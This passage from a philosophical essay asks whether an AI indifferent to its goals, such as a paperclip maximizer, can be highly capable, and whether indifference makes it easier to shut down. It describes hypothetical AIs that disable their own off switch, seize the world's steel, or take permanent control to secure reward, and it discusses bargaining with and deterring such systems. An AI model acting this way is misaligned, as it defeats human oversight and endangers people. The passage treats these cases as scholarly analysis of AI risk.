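- The machine can't reflect on its goals. He rules this out, because a superintelligence by definition can do whatever people can.
- It can reflect but wouldn't. It would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing these well is much of what intelligence is for. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
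- It would reflect but never revise. He thinks this is nearly right.
- It would revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rules this out, because a machine's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve.

The third possibility is the important one, and Häggström's case for it rests on goal integrity, the tendency to protect one's final goal from change. Goal integrity would keep the factory system from rewriting itself to promote human welfare, and Häggström thinks reflection wouldn't change that. If something prompted a paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, its criterion for "better" would still be the number of paperclips.

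Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose that a more powerful AI, whose own goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximizer and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees to adopt its captor's goal, the captor will instead build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer reflects on its final goal, works out that abandoning it would lead to more paperclips, and rewrites itself for that reason. This is the rational choice on the two classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not on a newer one that its supporters designed partly to resist blackmail.

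The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems really matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer protects the thought experiment, but if every machine that changes its mind is said to have had a different goal all along, no change of mind could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström concedes that this is somewhat circular, because he assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible.

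His description also fits some agents much better than others. A machine with one final goal has only that goal to judge by, whereas people have many and can judge one by the others, as when someone gives up an ambition because of what it is doing to their children. Häggström thinks this flexibility may be a symptom of confusion, since we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any. He may be right, but a machine that learned its goals from a lot of human writing might be confused in the same way. Whether it then revised its goals for the better would depend on which of them happened to be strongest, and even a good revision would come too late for us if the machine had already taken the steel.

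Häggström also answers the complaint about the two lists. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, so all fourteen are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible. For example, the more an agent knows, the harder it is for it to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

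The argument therefore depends on whether the thoughts are true, which depends on what they mean. One such thought is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of games the machine wins, and killing everyone leaves that number the same, then the utility is exactly zero, and a clever machine will reject the thought as false. If the thought instead means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, it is probably true. The machine can accept it, but Häggström imagines the machine replying, in effect, that it cares about Go instead.

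There might still be moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then obey. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning. He is sceptical of it but won't give it a probability of zero, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. It might not lower the risk by much. If the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible from each kilogram of matter, an obedient superintelligence would have a strong moral reason to take human beings apart, because our brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure.

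Dung gives a simpler reply, which his example of the unmoved professor of moral philosophy already suggests. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, but it need not be independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better at moral reasoning than anyone, but if its only final goal is paperclips, this skill gives it no motive to change that goal.

One objection is that people do change their final goals when they reflect on them. Dung has two responses. He suggests that we could think of our final goals as basic biological drives, such as hunger and the need for oxygen, which nobody revises. This is the weaker response, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on something else, and we want to explain what they act on. His other response is that in many AI systems, training fixes the goal by a process separate from the system's reasoning,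 which may not be true of people. This response depends on what training does, and we saw that a reward doesn't settle which goal a system ends up with.

Dung points out that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone has to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn some problem-solving ability. Müller and Cannon don't attempt this. They argue that the ability to reflect leads to a change of goal, but the objector needs to show that a system without certain goals would lack some ability.

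### Learning about facts and values together

Railton (2020) makes the most detailed attempt to connect goals with abilities, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He compares two accounts of how a machine might become sensitive to ethical considerations. In the first, engineers build a general intelligence and then add ethics, which somebody could presumably remove without making the machine less intelligent. In the second, there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or a broken promise. Removing the ethics might then damage the intelligence too.

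His case for the connection comes mostly from child development. A baby has to predict the people around her, because they are the most important causes in her life. To do this well, she must represent what they want and believe, even when it differs from what she wants and believes. Ethics requires the same ability to see a situation from another point of view. Children who are good at working out what others think also tend to get on better with their peers. By the age of three or four, children will resist an adult's instruction if they think it harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason.

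Learning also depends on trust. A child who believed nobody until she had proof that they were reliable would never get the proof, so she has to start by trusting people and become more selective later. Railton argues that much of human problem-solving depends on this kind of cooperation, and that language does too, since it works only if enough people use it sincerely. He expects these points to hold for agents in general because they don't depend on anything peculiar to humans.

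Adults seem to use the same abilities when they make moral judgements. Railton asked his students at the University of Michigan about puzzles in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. About 80% would pull a lever to divert it towards one person, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. A common explanation is that people recoil from using their own muscles to kill. So Railton asked about luring the man onto the track by beckoning to him from a distance, and 60% to 70% still said that one shouldn't. Most said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning the man, but pulling the lever made little difference to their trust. He suggests that the students were asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, which is as much a question about how people work as about right and wrong. These were informal classroom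 polls, and he calls them only suggestive.

The evidence that removing ethics damages intelligence is thinner. Railton cites research finding that psychopaths, who are supposed to be coolly rational, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves and others. They also have trouble sticking to long-term plans. But he reports that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well over long periods by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from being able to build and sustain one. This is true, and it may matter for whether a society of Machiavellians could do good science, but it is less relevant to a single machine that arrives after people have built the community and written down what it knows.

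The link between understanding people and treating them well is also the weakest part of the argument. Railton defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as the capacity to detect the relevant features and respond to them appropriately, but most of his evidence about prediction supports only the capacity to detect them. Someone who can tell that their friends would stop trusting them if they pushed the man could use that knowledge to behave well or to make sure nobody was watching. Railton notes that a machine might model other people's goals and give them weight in its own decisions, but modelling those goals better doesn't make the machine give them weight.

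All this is much weaker than the claim that a machine must see the value of its end to pursue it intelligently. Railton says that if there is a root connection, ethical responsiveness could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems and one not easily removed. But a feature that is hard to remove need not be necessary for intelligence, which is why Railton can accept the orthogonality thesis. His claims are also about responding to ethics in general, so they wouldn't show that a machine had to see anything good in paperclips.

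Weaker claims can matter more in practice, though. If systems that learn about the world also learn to be decent by default, then dangerous ones will be rare even if they are possible, and step 3 of the risk argument looks much less worrying. A later section covers experiments on whether values and abilities are linked in trained systems.

Railton himself doesn't now treat this connection as a reason to worry less about AI. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) still hold that general intelligence can't be separated from social intelligence and the capacity for ethical decision-making. But they add that millennia of selection gave humans pro-social emotions, while AI agents start without them. They conclude that giving these agents more autonomy brings more risk, and they compare the care needed in training them to the care needed in raising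 a child. Such care would be less necessary if ethical responsiveness came automatically with intelligence.

Their main reason for hope is partly different. AI agents will want the freedom and security to pursue their goals, whatever those are, and so will have reason to accept rules against domination and deceit, much as people do. This would give even a paperclip maximizer a motive to cooperate, for as long as others were strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

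### Applying an end to new cases

A goal has to apply to situations that nobody foresaw when setting it. An indifferent machine might be expected to go wrong in these situations, because words like "harm" or "paperclip" don't have rules that cover every case. Railton argues that even if we agreed on the fundamental principles of ethics, we would still need to know what counts as harm in a particular case, or when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. He says this understanding comes with long experience and isn't contained in the principles.

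The philosopher John McDowell made a related argument about concepts in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). The acts a community calls courageous may share no feature that we could describe in neutral terms, such as facing a certain amount of danger. They belong together because of the point of admiring them. So an outsider who ignored the admiration and looked only for a neutral pattern could memorise past examples and still not know which new acts count as courageous.

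In that paper, McDowell allows that an outsider can master an evaluative concept without sharing the community's admiration, as long as they try to make sense of it. An anthropologist, for example, can learn to apply another culture's idea of honour without wanting to be honourable by its standards. People often overstate his view as the claim that nobody can master an evaluative concept without sharing the concern behind it, which would mean that a machine that didn't care about justice couldn't reliably tell what was just. McDowell's earlier paper, *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), goes further than the later one. It argues that a person who sees no reason to act as virtue requires doesn't see the situation quite as the virtuous person does. Even this leaves open how much worse the unmoved person would be at predicting what the virtuous person will say.

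Even with paperclips, deciding what counts as one can depend on what they are for. Suppose the maximizer considers making clips a hundredth of a millimetre long, which would use far less steel. We would say these are not paperclips, because we know that people want paperclips to hold paper together and these couldn't hold any. The machine could learn this too, perhaps from a manufacturer's specification, without caring whether any paper stays together. If it got the answer wrong, it would turn the world's steel into useless specks, which would be no better for us.

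Someone who sees the good of having paperclips knows that an office needs a few boxes and that a billion would be a nuisance. A machine that sees nothing good in them has no reason to stop making them, and its goal of maximizing their number doesn't give it one. We could call this a failure to understand what paperclips are for, but it makes the machine dangerous without making it any worse at getting steel.

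Even a machine whose only final goal is paperclips has to weigh certainty against quantity. The factory system chose to seize the steel because that policy had the best average result. A more cautious rule would be to choose the policy whose worst result is best, and to settle ties by the average. Seizing the steel might produce no paperclips, while the other two policies produce at least 10 million each, so this rule would lead the system to persuade its owners to build more factories. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible doesn't settle which rule to use. Perhaps a being that saw some good in paperclips would have a view about how much a sure 50 million was worth. The machine only needs some rule, which its designers or its training could give it. Which rule it has matters a great deal to us, but it could follow either one consistently without seeing value in anything.

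So the argument is much stronger for ends such as justice or human health than for paperclips. If engineers tried to build a machine that pursued justice, and it had no grasp of why justice matters, it might do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. It would still be pursuing, perhaps very effectively, something that resembled justice in the cases its makers had checked, which is the danger described in step 3 of the risk argument. If indifferent machines can't understand our values, then it is hard to give them good goals.

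This view could still count against the paperclip maximizer in one way. To seize the world's steel, the machine would have to deal with people, who often act on evaluative concepts. They go on strike because a wage is unfair, or follow a leader because she is brave. If a machine that shared none of these concerns couldn't master the concepts, it would be bad at predicting us and therefore easier to stop. Its indifference would then have caused a loss of ability, which is what Dung's test requires.

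Railton is sympathetic to the connection between intelligence and ethics, but he gives a reason to doubt that the loss would be large. Even if nobody could fully understand "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without a pang of nostalgia, a machine with no feelings could represent enough of the line's meaning and use to choose it as a translation of the French original over the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?" Similarly, he says, a system can become skilled at modelling what is going on inside other people without reliving it. A con artist, for example, needs to know what his victims hold dear but doesn't need to share their values.

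### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky uses the example of an alien who pays a million dollars per paperclip to argue that seeing value in an end adds nothing to competence in pursuing it. The people who take the alien's money don't think paperclips are worth having for their own sake, but they would still be very good at making them. They would plan ahead, study metallurgy, and remember to grow food and eat it. Yudkowsky infers that an agent that pursued paperclips without being paid could be at least as good at it, because it would be answering the same questions about what leads to more paperclips.

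People don't always need to see something good in an end itself to pursue it intelligently. Some do excellent work on products they think are worthless, and a piece-worker who privately despises the product may outdo one who loves it.

A defender of evaluative grasp can reply that the paid workers do see good in something, namely the money and what it will buy. This is why they keep going when the work is dull and try something else when a method fails. Paperclips are only a means for them, and the guise of the good has always allowed people to want a thing because it is useful. The example replaces the value of the paperclips with the value of the pay, so it doesn't show what would happen if the workers saw value in neither.

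The rejoinder is right about what the example shows, but this doesn't settle whether only something the workers see as good could do what the pay does for them. The pay lets them rank plans and moves them to carry out the one at the top. Valuing each plan in the factory system's table at a million dollars per paperclip multiplies every number by a million and leaves the order unchanged. A mere drive towards paperclips could rank the plans in the same order, and a drive by definition moves the system to act. For the rejoinder to succeed, the pay must supply something further that a drive couldn't, and it isn't easy to say what this is.

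One candidate is a sense of proportion. The first policy in the table makes 10 million paperclips for certain, which would bring the workers $10 trillion. They couldn't spend it all, and few of them would risk it on a 30% chance of seizing the world's steel, even though the average payment would be higher. They value money for what it buys, and after a certain point it buys nothing more that they want, whereas the drive has no such point. So valuing the pay makes the workers less dangerous, but no worse at working out how to seize the steel if they wanted to.

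Another candidate is the ability to explore. To the objection that a paperclip maximizer would lack curiosity and so fall behind in science, Yudkowsky replies that if we can see that electromagnetism will be useful later, a sufficiently intelligent machine can too, and will study it for the sake of paperclips. This reply covers research whose usefulness somebody can foresee, but people have done a good deal of other research because they found the subject interesting. Railton also thinks that infants need a motive to learn beyond any particular purpose, and must find failed expectations uncomfortable in themselves.

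An agent moved only by its final goal may therefore never become very intelligent. But Railton describes a disposition to attend to surprises, and a drive is just a disposition. A machine could have this one alongside its drive to make paperclips, whether or not it also saw something good in knowledge. A curious paperclip maximizer would probably be more dangerous than an incurious one.

The payment argument compares people with people, and every human planner we could test sees good in something, so it can't settle whether an agent that saw no good in anything could plan at a superhuman level. Yudkowsky tries to fill this gap with mathematical descriptions of ideal agents, which work equally well whatever outcome we ask them to promote. Because these ideal agents need impossible amounts of computing power, he argues that an opponent must believe engineers will find efficient versions of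 agents that protect life but never of agents that make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect this. The challenge is fair, but the ideal designs leave out the shortcuts that any real system has to take, and caring about things might turn out to be useful in those shortcuts.

A defender of evaluative grasp could instead say that a capable planner has to see good in something, though not necessarily in its final goal. This fits the paid workers and every other human case, but it gives us little protection. A machine might see good in solving hard problems, while a mere drive set it the problem of making as many paperclips as possible. It would meet the requirement and still take the steel, so we would be reassured only if we knew that it also saw good in us.

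## The view that a system that does not care is a smaller danger

Someone can accept that an indifferent machine could be very capable and do terrible harm, and still think that a machine that cared about its goal would be worse. On this view, the danger from an indifferent machine is smaller but still real. Similarly, Müller and Cannon doubt that a purely instrumental AI would be a superintelligence but accept that it might cause a catastrophe.

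Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, took this position in *Desire homuncularism*, a talk he gave at the University of Hong Kong in spring 2025. He has since returned to the subject in other talks, such as "Agents that give a damn". His curriculum vitae (2026) lists no published paper on it, so the view is still a work in progress.

In his Manifund funding application, *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, Petersen recalls that he once tried to refute Bostrom and found the arguments harder to dismiss than he liked. He also grants that AlphaGo is clearly an optimizer that wins games, although intuitively it doesn't "give a damn" about winning. In the talk, he argues that a system indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool and would be easier to shut down safely. A system with "skin in the game" is more likely to fight for its goals, which he considers a more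 serious threat to our existence.

### What real caring would take

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) quote the line in a discussion of what caring involves. Haugeland's subject was the understanding of language, so the trouble he had in mind was mainly a lack of ability. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* uses the remark similarly, to contrast AI with human intelligence, which takes its direction from what we care about. Petersen treats this lack of caring as a reason to be less afraid of AI.

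Petersen also borrows the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with wanting and striving. He suggests that the phrase fits both AlphaGo and today's language models, which have complex models of the world but goals that may be no richer than a thermostat's.

Petersen's account of what is missing starts from a late change of mind by Daniel Dennett, who had long thought that reliable predictions were enough to justify ascribing desires to a system. As Petersen reads it, Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* suggested that a genuine mind must also be made of parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. Petersen extends this to desire, holding that complex desires about the world must consist of simpler ones. He calls this view homuncularism, after the homunculi, or little people, that philosophers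 sometimes imagine inside the head.

Dennett took the idea from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who tries to explain how purposes could arise from physics. Some physical processes last only while energy flows through them, and they tend to use up whatever keeps them going. A flame, for example, burns its fuel and goes out. In Deacon's simplest case, two such processes slow each other down, so both last longer. He thinks nature can build more and more elaborate purposes from such beginnings. A living thing lasts because its parts constantly work to maintain it, unlike a rock, which lasts only because it is hard to break.

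Petersen compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club to show what it would mean for a goal to come from the parts. The corporation's employees serve its goal of profit, which stays the same when one of them is replaced. The club's aims are a compromise among what its members want, so they change when members join or leave. Petersen describes this compromise as the Pareto frontier of the members' motivations, meaning the set of arrangements in which nobody could get more of what they want without somebody else getting less. For example, if some members of a walking club want steep hills and others want to see birds, the club will choose different walks after the birdwatchers leave.

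Petersen's second argument is that goals built in this way are harder to satisfy falsely. The metal strip in a simple thermostat bends in the same way whether the room is warm or somebody is holding a match to it. Dennett had argued that a thermostat with several kinds of sensor would represent the room's temperature more securely, because a false signal would have to get past all of them. Petersen applies this to goals: somebody could satisfy a corporation's single aim by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to satisfy the club falsely they would have to fool every member.

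Something can care about an end in Petersen's sense without seeing anything good in it. On Deacon's account, a bacterium might care in some minimal way about staying alive, because its parts work to keep it going, but few philosophers would say that it sees any good in this. A machine could therefore care about paperclips in Petersen's sense and still have no genuine desire for them. If so, showing that a paperclip maximizer doesn't really want paperclips would not show that it is one of the systems he thinks are easier to shut down.

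### Whether indifference makes a machine easy to switch off

AlphaGo doesn't care about winning, and anyone with access to the computer can turn it off. This seems to support Petersen's inference, but AlphaGo models only Go, so it can't represent the off switch. A chess engine doesn't care about anything either, yet it defends its king because its program scores losing the king as the worst possible outcome. It doesn't defend the computer it runs on, because the computer isn't on the board. To find out whether indifference makes a machine easy to switch off, we need to consider an indifferent machine whose model includes the off switch.

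The factory system's most productive policy includes disabling its own off switch, even if the system doesn't care about paperclips. (A later section covers the calculation behind this.) Petersen cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work to support the claim that a system with something at stake is more likely to fight. But Omohundro's chess computer protects itself because it has a goal and can plan, so his argument supports the claim that capable planners resist shutdown, whether or not they care.

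*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* gives a different reason to think of such systems as tools. The paper argues, from differences between belief and desire in machines, that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero cannot become a general agent, one that can act in many different contexts. This might reassure us about game-playing programs, since a system that can't widen its own range will never take its off switch into account. But the reassurance depends on the system being narrow, so it doesn't extend to a system designed to be general from the start.

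Designers have a good reason to let an AI agent choose its own sub-goals. As Chai and Railton point out, a user may be unable to specify in advance every plan and sub-goal that a task requires, especially when circumstances are uncertain. An agent is useful because the user can give it an end goal and leave it to work out the rest. Its sub-goals might then include staying switched on, even though nobody asked for this and the system cares about nothing.

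Caring doesn't reliably make a creature hard to stop. A mouse presumably cares a good deal about staying alive, but a person can easily catch it. Caring can also be a reason to give up control. A surgeon who cares about her patient, and not about her own part in the operation, will hand over to a colleague if her hand starts to shake.

Petersen's examples of a corporation and a club suggest the opposite of what he says about shutdown. The corporation keeps its aim even if every employee is replaced, and it will hire lawyers to defend itself, while the club may dissolve when its members lose interest. The comparison is rough, since many of the people defending a corporation care about their jobs. But if we had to stop one of the two organisations by removing its parts, the corporation would be harder to stop. Its goal would be easier to change if it were written down in one place, whereas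 to change the club's we would have to persuade each member. Whether that matters more than the difficulty of stopping it depends on whether we can find and edit a machine's goal. We may not be able to if the system learned its goal through training.

A better argument for Petersen's conclusion draws on Deacon. If every part of a system works to keep it going, the system resists destruction without reasoning about it. Bacteria, for example, swim away from some poisons. An indifferent system has no such tendency unless somebody builds it in or the system works out that being switched off would interfere with its goal. So among systems that can't plan well, those that care are probably harder to stop. This advantage of indifference shrinks as systems get better at planning, and the risk argument is about very capable planners. Some of the advantage might remain, since engineers could try to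 give an indifferent planner a goal that being switched off wouldn't affect, and nothing else in the system would make it resist.

Petersen's own account also limits how reassuring his view is. He suggests in the Manifund application that ordinary computers, with their separate processor and memory, might be incapable of genuine caring however sophisticated the program. He admits that the physical requirements may be so restrictive that no current AI system meets them. In that case, every current AI would be indifferent, including any that became capable of seizing power, so we couldn't use the distinction to identify the dangerous ones.

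### Bargaining, deterrence and blame

Whether a machine has genuine desires might affect how we could deal with it. We can bargain with a machine only if it prefers some outcomes to others, foresees the results of its choices, and expects us to keep our promises. A machine with a mere drive can have such preferences. If we offered the factory system a guaranteed supply of steel for 400 million paperclips in exchange for leaving its off switch alone, it would accept, because seizing the world's steel would yield only 300 million on average.

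Goals that are easy to satisfy falsely might even reduce what people must offer an AI in a bargain. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* imagines an AI called Alex that pursues reward. In one version, its developers want useful work from it, so they train against its misbehaviour and carry on. Alex eventually becomes confident that it can seize permanent control, and does so for the sake of reward. In another version, the developers ask Alex what it wants and convincingly promise to provide whatever takes few resources. They learn that it wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. If a failed takeover would mean no reward, Alex will keep to the deal as long as people have, for example, a one in twenty chance of stopping it. If that chance is below one in a hundred, the deal no longer protects them.

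Alex's goal is what Petersen calls thin, since a number in a computer would satisfy it. It would therefore be easy to make a deal with Alex, but without one it might still seize control so that nobody could lower the number.

Deterrence doesn't depend on caring either. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should be able to punish and reward AI agents directly, for reasons that don't depend on whether the agents are conscious. A competent agent will refrain from an offence if the penalty sets back its goal by more than the offence advances it. Suppose the factory system could make 5 million extra paperclips by dumping waste illegally, with an even chance of a fine that would reduce its output by 20 million. It would expect to lose 10 million paperclips to gain 5 million, so it would obey the law without feeling fear or guilt.

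They worry mainly about whom to punish. AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, and a penalty that falls on the wrong one deters nobody. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that would hold the money and computing power the AIs need for their goals. A court would then have something to take away. A self-maintaining system of Deacon's kind might be easier to deal with in this respect than a mere drive, because a natural boundary would mark off the thing that stood to lose.

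The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *The Legitimate Location, Extent, and Nature of Artificial Agency within Human Hierarchies*, argues that AI can't be held to account and doesn't reliably respond to incentives such as those created by justice systems. This needn't conflict with the proposal, which concerns capable agents with stable goals and a legal structure that doesn't yet exist. But bargaining and deterrence work only while people are strong enough to reward or punish, and a machine that could safely ignore our courts would do so whether or not it cared about anything.

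When we blame someone, we usually assume that they could have seen a reason to act otherwise. A machine that sees nothing as good or bad therefore seems a poor candidate for blame, and it would make more sense to blame the people who built or used it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of objectives set by others. If they are right, this affects who is responsible for the harm, but it doesn't make the harm less likely.

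Whether we could wrong the machine matters more, because it might affect what we do. Petersen thinks a system that really cares plausibly has interests, and that whether it cares bears directly on its moral status. People might then hesitate to switch it off, and it could exploit their hesitation. They would have less reason to hesitate over a system that cared about nothing, so indifference could make shutdown easier by changing our behaviour rather than the machine's. But a system without welfare might still have moral claims on us. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give something moral standing even if its life can't go well or badly for it.

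### Whether a mere drive could be worse

Genuine desire may seem to matter more for persuasion. If a machine made paperclips because it saw some good in them, we could try to convince it that they weren't worth the harm. If it had only a drive to make them, we could correct its estimates, such as its chance of seizing the steel, but we couldn't talk it out of its goal. One could therefore argue, contrary to Petersen, that a mere drive is more dangerous because the machine has no view of the good for us to challenge.

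The argument is weaker than it looks, because a machine that saw good in paperclips might still not respond to our reasons. Evidence might change its mind if seeing good is a belief. But if seeing good is closer to a perception, it might survive the evidence, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after we have measured both and found them equal. People who see good in what they do can also be very hard to persuade, and they may convert others to their cause. We wouldn't feel safe if a fanatic controlled the world's steel, even if the fanatic were open to argument in principle.

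Others hope that caring would make machines easier to trust. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) connects care with having a vulnerable body that needs upkeep. It calls for artificial agents that can maintain themselves and robustly align with others, especially as robots move into caring work. But a machine that had to maintain itself would have something to lose, which is what worries Petersen. Whether it was safer would depend on whether it also came to care about us, which the need to maintain itself doesn't guarantee.

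There is better support for the idea that indifferent systems bring a danger of their own, because people may not notice that they are dealing with an opponent. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* gives the example of a video recommendation program trained to maximise viewing time. We tend to recognise agents by features such as a body, self-initiated movement and coherent behaviour over time. The program has no body and acts only when somebody uses it, but it pursues its objective very effectively, adapts to each user and learns, which makes it a difficult opponent. A runner knows to be careful when a stray dog growls at her, but the program gives its users no such warning.

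Crook calls one system adversarial to another if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on the other acting against its own considered goals. The first system need not represent those goals or want to defeat them. Suppose Alice means to be asleep by eleven, but a program that behaves as if it were maximising her watching time gets the most when she stays up until one. The program is adversarial to her even though it cares nothing about her sleep. Crook argues that this combination of adversarial behaviour and indifference helps to explain digital addiction.

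He doesn't compare the program with one that cares, so he doesn't show that a mere drive is worse. But Alice's case counts against the idea that an indifferent system is safe because we can easily switch it off. The program doesn't resist, and she could close it at any time, yet she keeps watching.

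## Whether the guise of the good predicts anything about behaviour

Alice's video program keeps her up until one in the morning whether or not it wants anything. Wanting might make a difference in a machine that had to plan for years against human opposition. But denying that the machine wants paperclips weakens the risk argument only if we can infer from this that it would act differently.

Whether the guise of the good predicts anything about behaviour depends on what it is to see something as good, and its defenders disagree about that. Some think it is a belief, and some think it is more like an appearance. Others think a relation to some good is part of what makes a movement a pursuit. On each reading we can ask whether the paperclip drive is a desire and, if it isn't, what the machine would be unable to do.

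### Seeing good as a belief

On the belief reading, seeing good in something means believing that there is something good about it. Tenenbaum cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes intentional actions as those people take because of "a belief that there is some good in them".

If we extend this to desire, the factory system doesn't desire paperclips, because it doesn't believe they are good. Hardly anyone doubts that small children and animals have desires, but they presumably have no beliefs about goodness. Tenenbaum points out that on the belief reading they would then have no desires, or at least not the kinds we have. Some defenders of the guise of the good reply that something can strike a child as good before the child has the concept of goodness. Others restrict the thesis to intentional action.

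Suppose a defender of the guise of the good accepts that a cat doesn't desire the mouse it is hunting. The cat still waits by the hole and still follows the mouse round the sofa, so we haven't learned that cats hunt less well than we thought. Similarly, we learn nothing about the factory system's chance of getting the steel by learning that it has no beliefs about goodness.

People also sometimes act without seeing any point in what they do. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, begins with a man called Dave, who knelt in the road one night in front of an oncoming car. The driver stopped in time and asked what he was doing. Dave said he didn't know, and 25 years later he still couldn't explain it. Boswell concludes that Dave had no reason of his own for kneeling, not that he couldn't have knelt.

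### Seeing good as an appearance

Tenenbaum prefers to compare desire with belief. When you believe that it is raining, you take it to be true that it is raining, but you needn't also think "it is true that it is raining". (If every belief required a further belief like this, that belief would require another, and so on forever.) In the same way, when you want a walk, you take the walk to be good without having to think "a walk would be good". Taking the walk to be good is part of the attitude of wanting, not part of what the attitude is about.

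Tenenbaum's version accounts better for desires that people disown. The philosopher Gary Watson imagined a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees no value in doing so. Tenenbaum can say that the attack appears good to the player even though he doesn't believe it is, as in an optical illusion. His version also covers animals and infants, because his 2007 book *Appearances of the Good* holds that they pursue things as if those things were good, even though they have no thoughts about goodness.

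It is hard to see why a cat should pass this test and the factory system fail it. The system also pursues paperclips as if they were good. It ranks policies by how many paperclips they would produce, gives up a smaller number for a larger one, and keeps trying when a method fails. If this is enough, the system does see good in paperclips and the denial is false.

A defender might answer that the cat has something extra, such as a feeling of attraction to the mouse. The denial could then be true, but only because the defender has added a condition beyond the pattern of pursuit. Adding that condition doesn't show whether the pattern could occur without the feeling.

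The view that pursuing something is enough for taking it to be good faces a problem that Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* raises in a different context. Someone committed to a celibate life may still want sex. Orsi argues that if desiring something means taking it to be good, this must be a conflict between two evaluations as well as two motives. Otherwise the word "good" would be "a mere embellishment". The same problem arises for the factory system. If saying that it takes paperclips to be good means only that it ranks policies by the number of paperclips, then saying so adds no new fact to our description.

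Boswell holds, more strictly, that someone who acts for a reason must be guided by the good through some mental access to it. Otherwise her guidance is "blind", like that of a physical system that settles towards a stable state. Armstrong's marble, which rolls to the bottom of the bowl from wherever we drop it, is blind in this sense.

The factory system has a mere drive, but it represents the steel, the owners and its own off switch, and it can go round obstacles that would stop a marble. It lacks access only to anything good about paperclips. By Boswell's standard it doesn't act for reasons, but this doesn't make it clumsy.

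### Relation to a good as part of what pursuit is

Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, think that critics find the guise of the good puzzling because they start from the wrong account of action. On this account, which many philosophers hold, an action is a bodily movement caused in the right way by mental states such as desires. If so, a state that represents its object as good could cause exactly the same movements as one that doesn't, and it seems arbitrary to insist that desires represent their objects as good.

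Boyle and Lavin start instead from the way we explain a smaller activity by a larger one. A cat is crouching because it is stalking a bird, and a man is mixing eggs and flour because he is baking a cake. We don't explain rain this way. It isn't falling past the treetops because it is watering the plants.

Boyle and Lavin argue that such explanations apply only to something with a certain kind of nature, whose powers keep one another going. An animal that finds food can heal its injuries, and once healed, it can look for more food. The ends that belong to its kind set a standard by which the animal does well or badly. People are aware of their ends and can ask what reasons there are for an action. Boyle and Lavin argue that a full answer has to end with something the person takes to be good and that connects with the general aims of creatures like us.

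It isn't clear whether the paperclip drive counts as a desire on this account. The explanation "It is buying steel because it is making paperclips" has the right form. It also passes a test that Boyle and Lavin use to exclude machines such as a tumble dryer, because we can rephrase it with "in order to". The factory system buys steel in order to make paperclips, but the dryer doesn't shake in order to run its spin cycle.

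Perhaps the factory system fails because it isn't alive. But a maximizer that repaired itself, found its own energy and copied itself would have powers that supported one another, much as an animal's do. Making paperclips wouldn't be one of them, since paperclips do nothing to keep the machine running. So we might have to say that the machine really pursued its own survival but not the paperclips it survived to make. Boyle and Lavin could avoid this odd result by saying that the machine's ends are really its builders' ends, but that is hard to maintain once the machine is working against them.

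One of their claims looks like a prediction. They say that if a rational agent reflects on an action and doesn't accept that there is anything good about it, he has thereby changed his mind about doing it. They allow that appetite sometimes overrides reason, which they call a "mutiny", but deny that this could be the normal case. So a maximizer that was a rational agent and saw nothing good in paperclips would usually stop making them.

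This would be very good news, but it depends on how Boyle and Lavin define a rational agent. On their account, a subject has the power of practical reason only if its reflection on what to do generally determines what it does. If the machine reflected, found nothing good in paperclips and kept making them for a century, they would have to conclude that it had no practical reason. We would find out whether the machine was a rational agent by seeing whether it stopped, so we couldn't predict that it would stop because it was a rational agent. Dung's unmoved professor of moral philosophy raises the same difficulty.

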